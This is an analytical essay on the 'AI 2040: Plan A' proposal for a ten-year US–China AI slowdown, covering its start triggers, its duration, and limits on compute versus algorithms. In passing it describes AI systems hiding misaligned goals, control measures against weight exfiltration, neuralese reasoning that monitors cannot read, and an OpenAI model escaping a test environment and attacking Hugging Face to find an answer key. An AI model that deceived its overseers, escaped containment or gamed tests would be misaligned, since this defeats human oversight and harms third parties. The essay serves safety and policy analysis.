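# Designing a ten-year US–China slowdown of AI, timed to the automation of AI research

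## What the proposal is and where it came from

A ten-year US–China slowdown of AI is a proposed agreement between the two countries that lead in building frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. Each would slow the pace at which its companies make those systems more capable and let the other check that it was doing so. The slowdown would start around when AI systems can do most AI research themselves. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released the fullest design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the two governments put off superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

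### Two inputs and a feedback loop

AI developers make their systems more capable in two ways. They can use more compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI. (The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.) They can also find better methods and better data, so that the same compute produces a more capable system, which researchers call algorithmic progress. These gains multiply. If a company gets ten times as many chips and also finds methods that need a tenth of the operations for the same result, its next model will be about as capable as one trained with a hundred times the compute using the old methods.

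The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. The estimate is in the background reading for *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026. Chips need factories, power stations and money, but the bottleneck for algorithmic progress is people, who have to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. No company can double its number of good researchers in seven months.

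That bottleneck would disappear once AI research was automated, meaning that AI systems did most of the work and people no longer set the pace. A company could then add researchers by running more copies of a program. Each improvement the copies found would make the next copies smarter or cheaper to run, which would bring further improvements sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that this automation has already started. He said AI writes huge amounts of the code at OpenAI and Anthropic, though people have not yet handed over the research as a whole. Once they do, he guesses, superintelligence might follow in roughly a few months to a year. Such a rapid rise in capability, caused by AI systems improving AI systems, is usually called an "intelligence explosion."

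However, a feedback loop does not necessarily lead to an explosion. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress speeds up only if each gain adds more research capacity than the next gain of the same size uses up. Otherwise, it takes more and more AI researchers just to maintain the same pace. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks steeply diminishing returns make an explosion from software alone unlikely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints Naam's criticism in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that good models support the opposite conclusion, and that the authors' scenarios do not rely on software alone.

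Experiments also take compute, and the supply of compute does not grow faster just because researchers think faster. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute makes research about three times faster, and a hundred times makes it about ten times faster. He offers this as a guess, but much of the plan depends on it, because chips are physical objects that governments can find and count.

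### Why start at that point

The slowdown is meant to allow time for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Kokotajlo thinks this will take years because the worst failures may be invisible. A system clever enough to notice that its goals differ from its developers' might hide the difference until it no longer needed to, so developers cannot rely on finding and fixing the fault through testing.

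The authors oppose slowing down as early as possible because they want AI systems to do most of the safety research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even a decade probably would not be enough if only humans did it. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human level, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could solve the problem in a few years. One of his co-authors estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that the work needs perhaps hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed. A decade that ended before AI could help would cover only a small part of that.

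Another reason not to wait much longer is that the plan's safety case depends on methods that may not work on a superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, makes this case in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He relies on what researchers call control, which means that people keep the AIs in guarded data centres and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. The data connections would be so narrow that smuggling out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, would take decades. Alexander thinks that with enough care these measures would contain an AI at the level of a top human expert, but not a superintelligence.

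So the proposal depends on a range of capability in which AI can do the research but people can still stop it. That range may be narrow. In July 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to be taking a hacking test in a sealed environment broke out and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answer key. The environment was far less guarded than the data centres Alexander describes, but the model escaped it without being as capable as a human researcher. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a full halt, worries instead that people and AIs working on alignment together would probably settle on wrong answers and then go ahead, which containment would not prevent.

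### From a ranking of plans to a scenario

The letter A and the ten years both appear in an earlier post by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) sorts responses to the risk by how much political will each would take, and estimates how much time for safety work each would yield. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which needs the most political will, and at 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes an effort. Even so, he concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, which need little more than a willing company or a small team inside one.

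The other ancestor is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, companies automate AI research in 2027, and the story ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. US Vice President JD Vance read it. A common complaint was that it described what might go wrong but offered no plan, which *AI 2040* now provides. Thomas Larsen led the *AI 2040* project and wrote it with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

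The letters changed meaning between Greenblatt's version and *AI 2040*. Greenblatt used them to describe how much support safety work has. *AI 2040* uses them for the choices facing a US president in 2029, in order of speed.

| Plan | Greenblatt, October 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international agreement; about ten years | Verified slowdown with China; superintelligence in 2040 |
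| B | US government secures one to three years of lead time | Slow down a little, and hold China back by export controls, sabotage or even strikes |
| C | Leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | Slow down by a few months, while staying ahead of China |
| D | Small team inside a company, with little backing and limited compute | Race at full speed |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | (none) |
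| S | (none) | Full and indefinite halt |

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Greenblatt also thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for.

They wrote it as a year-by-year story because they think many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody spells out what they would involve. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny". The story makes one large unrealistic assumption, that the American government makes good choices. Everyone else follows their own interests, and foreign governments try to thwart the United States when they would benefit. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of the scenario, objects that readers cannot easily tell which events the authors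 recommend and which they included for realism. His complaint is fair, and it also applies to the dates and growth figures, which are estimates of what would happen if governments followed the authors' advice.

### The timeline and the four principles

In the scenario, AI is the leading issue in the 2028 US election, and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029. From about 2030, the participating governments, called the Consortium, hold back algorithmic progress and let capability rise slowly, mostly through added compute. Without the deal, companies would have built AI that matches top human experts in essentially every profession, and then superintelligence, in 2030. Under the deal, they reach the top-expert level only in the mid-2030s, and the governments then stop them from going any further while a vast number of AIs work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident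 in the results of that work, they give the AIs some final powers, such as a veto over the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. The ten years refer to the whole delay, from 2030 to 2040, and the complete pause takes up about half of it. Larsen's median date for superintelligence without a deal is 2030; Kokotajlo expects it sooner.

Kokotajlo described four principles for the deal to 80,000 Hours. The first is to gain time: governments would forbid companies to let AI improve AI as fast as it can, so that progress continued at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades. Kokotajlo says this is a pause only in some sense, and very much not in another, because even AI held at expert level would transform the economy.

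The second is total research transparency. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but keep customers' conversations private and model weights secure. Outside scientists could then study the methods, and a rival government or a suspicious citizen could see what values a company was training into its AI.

The third principle, diffusing AI broadly, means that several companies in several countries should reach a similar level, so that no single firm or government controls all the best AI. Kokotajlo expects this to happen largely by itself if the first two principles hold, because followers catch up when nobody is racing ahead and everybody can read the methods.

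Making progress reversible, the last of the four, addresses a danger the deal itself would create. Companies would keep building data centres throughout the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute and, by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, go three to ten times faster than the race the deal had prevented. Under the proposal, both sides would therefore be able to destroy the data centres built since the signing, which would put them back roughly where they began.

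The United States and China would start the slowdown, and other countries with large AI programmes or a place in the chip supply chain would join. Each government would regulate its own companies and inspect what the others were doing, without a world regulator.

### The objection that superintelligence is not near

The slowdown isn't worth the sacrifices it requires if superintelligence is far off. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, has argued for years that it is. Lee (2024), in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, expected no intelligence explosion this decade, and perhaps none ever. A month after *AI 2027* appeared, his *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress* (2025) rejected its fast takeoff in 2027. When Plan A came out, he found it so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin, citing an "epistemic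 chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who do not. This objection concerns what such a system could do, whenever it arrived. If Lee is right, an AI might beat every expert and still be unable to overpower a country, and there would be much less reason to delay it.

Supporters of the plan accept the objection's implication. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, says adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

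The authors reply mostly by pointing to trends. The evaluation group METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, based on how long a person would need. That length has grown exponentially for years and lately, Kokotajlo says, faster than exponentially, although the newest models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure the trend clearly. He also argues from revenue that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and that a company would have the necessary AI well before it earned that much, perhaps at $1 trillion to $4 trillion. OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year for a decade, and would be very high by the early 2030s if that continued. Another argument is that sceptics have kept naming things deep learning would never manage, such as common-sense reasoning or working autonomously, and it has managed them within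 a couple of years. Kokotajlo thinks the strongest remaining candidate for such a limit is that AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn a task. He thinks this matters little for AI research, where companies can generate examples in bulk and score them by whether the resulting model performs better.

A longer reply, AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues against the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It disputes, among other claims, that AI progress has strict speed limits and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.

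The trends are good evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because coding is a large part of that research and METR measured coding. They are much weaker evidence that automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year or so, and they do little to resolve Lee's doubt about how powerful the result would be. Nobody has observed that step or its result. Revenue is the weakest evidence, because a company could earn trillions from systems that do ordinary jobs competently.

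Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he cannot tell which of the two worlds he is in. He suggests that both camps agree in advance on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Each side should be willing to sign, since each expects events to prove it right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, because developers have already crossed so many supposed red lines with little hesitation. Alexander thinks the equipment for inspecting data centres would take one to two years to get ready, so governments that waited for the trigger before preparing might not be ready until the year they had hoped to slow down was over.

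## When the slowdown should start and how long it should last

Buterin's example of a trigger, unemployment above 25%, would be easy to measure but would probably come too late, since AI could take over AI research long before unemployment got that high. Plan A ties the start to a technical milestone called the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. People might still choose the experiments and interpret the results at that point, so the milestone falls somewhat before the automation of AI research as a whole.

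In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before the milestone. One author thinks this is workable but that an earlier start would be better. Starting at the milestone or later would make covert projects (AI development on chips that one side hides from the other) far more dangerous. Such a project would begin with AI that could already do its programming, so it would need fewer people and could get more out of a small stock of chips. The same author admits that a later start would be easier politically, because governments will be readier to take unprecedented steps once AI has had larger effects on the world.

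Nobody can observe that full automation of coding is a year away, so governments would have to act on something else, such as a date, a test of what AI can do, or a measurement of how much faster AI research has become.

### Dates and tests

A date is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it is only as reliable as the forecast used to set it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 three months later (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If two governments had agreed in January to start the slowdown a year before his forecast date, they would have chosen late 2028. By April, his median forecast for the milestone was earlier than that.

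The scenario's own date for the deal, 2029, has aged in the same way. In November 2026 its authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless AI development was deliberately slowed. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If the superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, a 2029 deal would come well after the milestone it was supposed to precede. But other forecasts are later, so 2027 could be too early. The think tank IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If that model is right, a treaty dated to 2027 would have imposed its burdens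 years before it needed to.

A capability test avoids the forecast, but somebody has to decide what score should start the slowdown. One natural candidate is METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite length would. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required length, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The group now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extrapolate from that.

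Coding is also only part of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models do another part, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time within a total of 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each of the eight tasks, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each task. A model's score is the expert's chip time divided by the model's chip time for the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 scores 2.

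Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. GPT-4, from 2023, had scored 0.03. Among the leading models, the score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, ignoring how much chip time they took. That measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. Inspectors who tracked only final results would therefore have missed the acceleration that appeared when chip time was counted.

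The level is also debatable. The tasks give quick, clear feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to make that drop statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component, though neither did the human experts' submissions, and the test does not cover choosing which problems to work on. But the models might do much better if anyone spent as much on them as on the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn sensibly keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this would be awkward in a treaty, because a government that had to restrain its companies over a test result would want to see the test.

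### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

Measuring the speed of AI research directly would come closest to what the agreement is about. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

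METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

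It is less certain how much of this comes from AI doing the research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, which was less than three months old, had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a multiplier of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

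A doubling of overall progress also implies that AI is speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work:

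(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes even more labour. Cotra's rough guess is a factor of ten today, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. The calculation depends on a very simple model, and she calls the result very uncertain, but it suggests that a trigger set at twice the normal pace would fire late. Researchers would already be working several times faster by the time overall progress had doubled, and it took about a year of scores before the change was visible.

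Governments could look for earlier signs inside the companies, but these are easier to misread. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. That does not mean their research is eight times faster. In the discussion of Thomas Kwa's analysis of that figure, one participant said their team could now try more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey results gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

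### How a threshold gets disputed

Anthropic's safety policy already contains a trigger of this kind, and the 2026 argument over it gives some idea of what two governments would face. Cotra explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

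In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

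In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of METR's assessment, the company had already met it.

All this happened within about three months, at one company that had invited the evaluators in. Under a treaty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 might decide whether several companies had to stop their most valuable work, and each would have a reason to choose a baseline that kept it below the threshold. Including expected speed-up, as Anthropic's policy does, means the threshold is reached earlier. But a government would then have to accept another government's forecast, possibly a rival's, as grounds for restraint.

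Outsiders may not see the effect. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability, with the release of Claude Mythos, and progress at the old pace otherwise. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR could take them into account because Anthropic shared their benchmark scores, though it did not give METR unrestricted access to the models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Beijing would have to take the rest on trust, and so would Washington if the speed-up happened in a Chinese company.

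IFP nevertheless favours thresholds. It proposes that governments specify in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and shift people and compute away from them if a threshold is crossed. Even people who doubt that automation will speed up progress could accept such a rule, because they would expect it never to apply. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. In that case, a threshold based on the speed-up itself would never be crossed, whereas a date or a coding test would start the slowdown anyway.

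A threshold makes more sense for deciding when to tighten limits than for deciding when to start the agreement. Negotiating and preparing inspection equipment both take time, and both could begin without agreement on whether the true figure is 1.4 or 2. The Plan A team has largely stopped waiting for a trigger. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, the start date the team called workable is about now, or already past. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard over Plan A or a full halt. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

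### Why about ten years

Lifland wants the slowdown to last many years because he does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. Most of the reasons not to wait fifty years concern what could go wrong with the agreement in the meantime. Alexander lists several on Astral Codex Ten and concludes that governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

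His greatest worry is that the agreement would fall apart. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. These cases show that arms agreements end, but their durations differ so much that they give little indication of when a new one would.

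One of Plan A's authors puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down, or degrade in some significant way, at about 50% over the first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, call it *r*, the agreement survives ten years with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives *r* ≈ 0.067, or about 6.7% a year. Over 25 years the chance of breakdown would then be

1 − 0.5^(25/10) ≈ 0.82

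or about 82%. Over fifty years it would be 97%. A five-year agreement would face a risk of only 29%, so on these numbers every added year needs to bring enough safety work to justify itself.

But a constant rate is a strong assumption. Suppose half of all possible agreements are fragile, with a 90% chance of failing within ten years, and the other half are sturdy, with a 10% chance. The average over ten years is still 50%, but most agreements that survived the first decade would be sturdy and so less likely to fail in the second. The chance of breakdown over 25 years would then be about 61% instead of 82%. Better inspection tools could lower the risk further. But the risk could also rise as the stock of chips grew and new leaders replaced those who signed the deal. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so the 82% is best read as an illustration of how risk accumulates.

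A longer slowdown also gives covert projects more time. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that China could hide about 1.5% of its compute and would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with it. If this is right, a much longer slowdown might let the side that cheats get ahead.

The falling cost of AI also limits how long a slowdown can last, because an agreement between governments works only while dangerous systems need data centres large enough to find. Alexander expects that training which takes a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only the equipment of a university laboratory, and then nobody could be sure that others were complying.

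How soon that happens depends on how fast the cost of training falls, which may differ from how fast the price of using a trained model falls. If training costs fell 13-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $450,000 after three years, and inspectors would be very unlikely to find every project of that size. If training costs only halved each year, the same run would still cost about $1 million after ten years. Both rates are assumptions, and the slowdown itself would prevent part of the decline by restricting algorithmic progress. Falling costs are therefore a good reason to expect a limit on how long the slowdown can last, but it is hard to estimate that limit from them.

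Alexander adds that advanced AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The longer governments delay, the safer AI becomes, but the longer the world faces these other risks without it. He thinks this consideration alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the other considerations would, though still decades, not centuries.

### What the years are for

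*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the risk of an AI takeover is reduced by the amount of relevant safety work done, rather than by the number of years a slowdown lasts. A well-used five years could achieve more than a badly used ten. Much depends on how soon capable AI systems can safely join in the research, and on whether people study the right kind of system. If the world had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers might have spent years on safety methods and then discarded most of them. A slowdown also helps more if companies use it to adopt safer methods that need extra compute, a burden known as a safety tax.

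A slowdown could do harm if it started too early or was run badly enough. Governments might use up their political support and the leading companies might use up their lead, while the world's stock of chips grew and made any later race faster. The author still thinks even a simple slowdown is probably better than none, but would not count on it.

Starting early is compatible with freezing capability later if signing the agreement and freezing capability are separate decisions. Signing early gives each side more time to find the other's chips before hidden ones become dangerous. Capability can then keep rising until AI is good enough to do much of the safety research. In the scenario, the governments sign in 2029 and stop further progress only in the mid-2030s. If the treaty froze capability at signing, they would have to choose between these two benefits.

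The author also estimates the chance of a "great future." It is 95% with ten years of Plan A, if the plan is carried out well and events follow the scenario. It is 50% with ten years of crude compute caps and no exemption for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. By these estimates, moving from a crude slowdown to a good one adds more (45 percentage points) than moving from no slowdown to a crude one (30 points).

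These estimates are one co-author's judgement, with no past cases to check them against, and Plan A's other co-authors don't all share them. A 95% chance of a great future leaves 5% for every other outcome, but Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe alone at roughly 15% if something like Plan A happens. The 95% also assumes the agreement stays on course for the full ten years, which the co-author's colleague gives only a 50% chance. If a failed agreement left the world no better off than having none, signing Plan A would give about a 58% chance of a great future (half of 95% plus half of 20%), and the same calculation would give crude caps 35%. The true figures could be lower, since a race that resumed with more chips might be worse than the one the agreement had prevented, or higher, since some of the failures in that 50% are only partial.

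## Which to limit: computing power or algorithms

The crude slowdown in those estimates caps compute. Plan A instead holds back algorithmic progress and lets the world's compute grow roughly ten-thousandfold by 2040. Even people who want a slowdown disagree about whether governments should limit compute or algorithms.

### Plan A's answer

In the scenario, the participating governments can see all AI research. If one objects to a method, they discuss it and may agree to ban it. Regulators push companies towards algorithmic improvements that a hidden project would struggle to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks, software tailored to particular chips, or methods that work only at very large scale.

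The governments would also set a ceiling on how capable models may become. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that the United States and China would raise the ceiling together and at the same rate until the mid-2030s pause at top-expert level. Meanwhile, existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would train models up to the ceiling in monitored data centres.

The stock of compute would grow quickly in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the growth path from one of the scenario's technical supplements, in which compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (roughly fivefold) from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year (26% to 100%) from 2034 to 2040.

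At the early rate, the world would add compute faster in the first years of the slowdown than it does in the current race. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and even the seven-month doubling time mentioned earlier works out at only 3.3 times a year. In those first years, only the limits on algorithms and capability would slow AI down.

Algorithms would still improve somewhat under Plan A. In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, AI Futures Project says that solving alignment without some algorithmic progress as a side effect is probably impossible. In making estimates, one co-author assumes that half of all capability gains under the plan would come from algorithms and data, and half from training compute.

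### Why the authors prefer compute

Chips are easier to keep away from a covert project than ideas are. Guards can watch a data centre, but a researcher can carry a new method out in their head, and nobody can recall a method once it is public. The same co-author estimates that if companies published their research, about 67% of the progress from algorithms and data would reach covert projects in a usable form. For progress that comes from training compute, which a thief could get only by stealing the trained model, the figure is 10%. With half the progress coming from each, the share that leaks is

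0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%

The more a slowdown relies on limiting algorithms, the closer that share gets to 67%. These figures are one person's guesses, but ideas would leak more than guarded hardware under almost any assumptions.

Growth in legal compute also makes hidden compute matter less. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip), or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. If the legal stock grows a hundredfold and the hidden stock doesn't grow, that share falls to about 0.0025%. The project might still build something dangerous, but its rivals would have vastly more AI.

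Extra compute can also make safer but less efficient methods practical. Today's leading models write out their reasoning in text before they answer, and people or other AIs can read that text for signs of deception. A model might reason more efficiently in neuralese, passing long strings of numbers from one step of its thinking to the next without turning them into words, but nobody can yet read those numbers reliably. A company in a race would be tempted to switch if neuralese gave it a better model for the same money. Under a verified agreement, governments could ban neuralese and companies could use more chips to make up for the lost performance. If readable reasoning needed ten times the compute for the same capability, hundredfold growth in compute by 2033 would cover that and leave a factor of ten for progress.

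### Whether governments can slow algorithms

Part of the proposed answer is that open publication removes much of the reward for inventing better methods, since competitors can copy them at once. But researchers also find publishing rewarding. A podcast host argued to Romeo Dean, a co-author, that letting researchers publish would recreate academic life inside well-funded companies, which DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to offer to attract people. According to a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean found the point compelling and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

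In AI Futures Project's scenario, those regulators face a hard case when researchers come to think they can build an AI capable of continual learning, meaning that it keeps learning on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice, and a frantic public argument follows. Continual learning would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine safety cases that depend on studying a model before release, because the model could pick up new abilities afterwards. Any covert project would also get the idea without having to do the research.

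Everyone in that story notices the breakthrough. One commenter on the announcement imagines a less dramatic case, which seems more likely. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model is also smarter and that the paper leaves out important details. The American agency responsible has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a seemingly small improvement. The commenter doubts that rules on algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and would trust governments much more to control chips and factories.

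The story is invented, but the weakness it illustrates is real. Many small improvements could add up to a large one, even if none of them was worth a confrontation. The capability ceiling offers some protection because it limits the result whatever the method. However, governments would then need a capability test that both sides accepted, and it would have all the difficulties of a test used to trigger the slowdown.

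### The dry tinder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has made the most developed objection to Plan A's choice. He argues that the chips built during the slowdown, known as the compute overhang, would speed up a race if the agreement failed. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with huge structures of dry tinder to study the fire.

Davidson works from an estimate he attributes to the Plan A authors, that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After *n* orders of magnitude of growth, the explosion would be 5ⁿ times faster. The growth path gives about two orders of magnitude by the start of 2033 and about four by 2040:

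5² = 25

5⁴ = 625

An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040. The 2040 figure is sensitive to the growth rate in the later years. The speed-up by then would be about 240 times at 0.1 orders of magnitude a year and about 1,600 times at 0.3.

Kokotajlo's own rule of thumb is lower, at about three times faster instead of five, and he repeated it to Lawfare when the host raised Davidson's objection. The two estimates differ considerably over four orders of magnitude.

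| Effect of ten times the compute | A one-year explosion after collapse in 2033 | After collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 times faster (Davidson's figure) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| About 3 times faster (Kokotajlo's guess) | 5 weeks | Under 4 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe because more chips cannot speed up some work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the example of an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. More compute allows more such experiments side by side, but nobody can learn from the first batch until the week is over. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on working in parallel could likewise delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. If just 5% of a year's work had to happen at its original speed, that part alone would take 18 days. That is still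 very little time for governments to notice a race, agree on what is happening and stop it, so the objection still holds, in a weaker form.

Davidson adds that banned software methods would accumulate too. Companies would publish new methods, and the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government or company that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods almost at once, on top of the extra chips. There would also be more possible defectors. In the scenario, the American share of the world's compute falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while companies in many countries catch up on methods because everyone can read them. If any of these possible defectors could reach superintelligence in a week, each would have a reason to go first for fear that another might.

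How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. Plan A looks much worse to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion, because on that view the plan could, if it failed, cause the explosion it was supposed to prevent.

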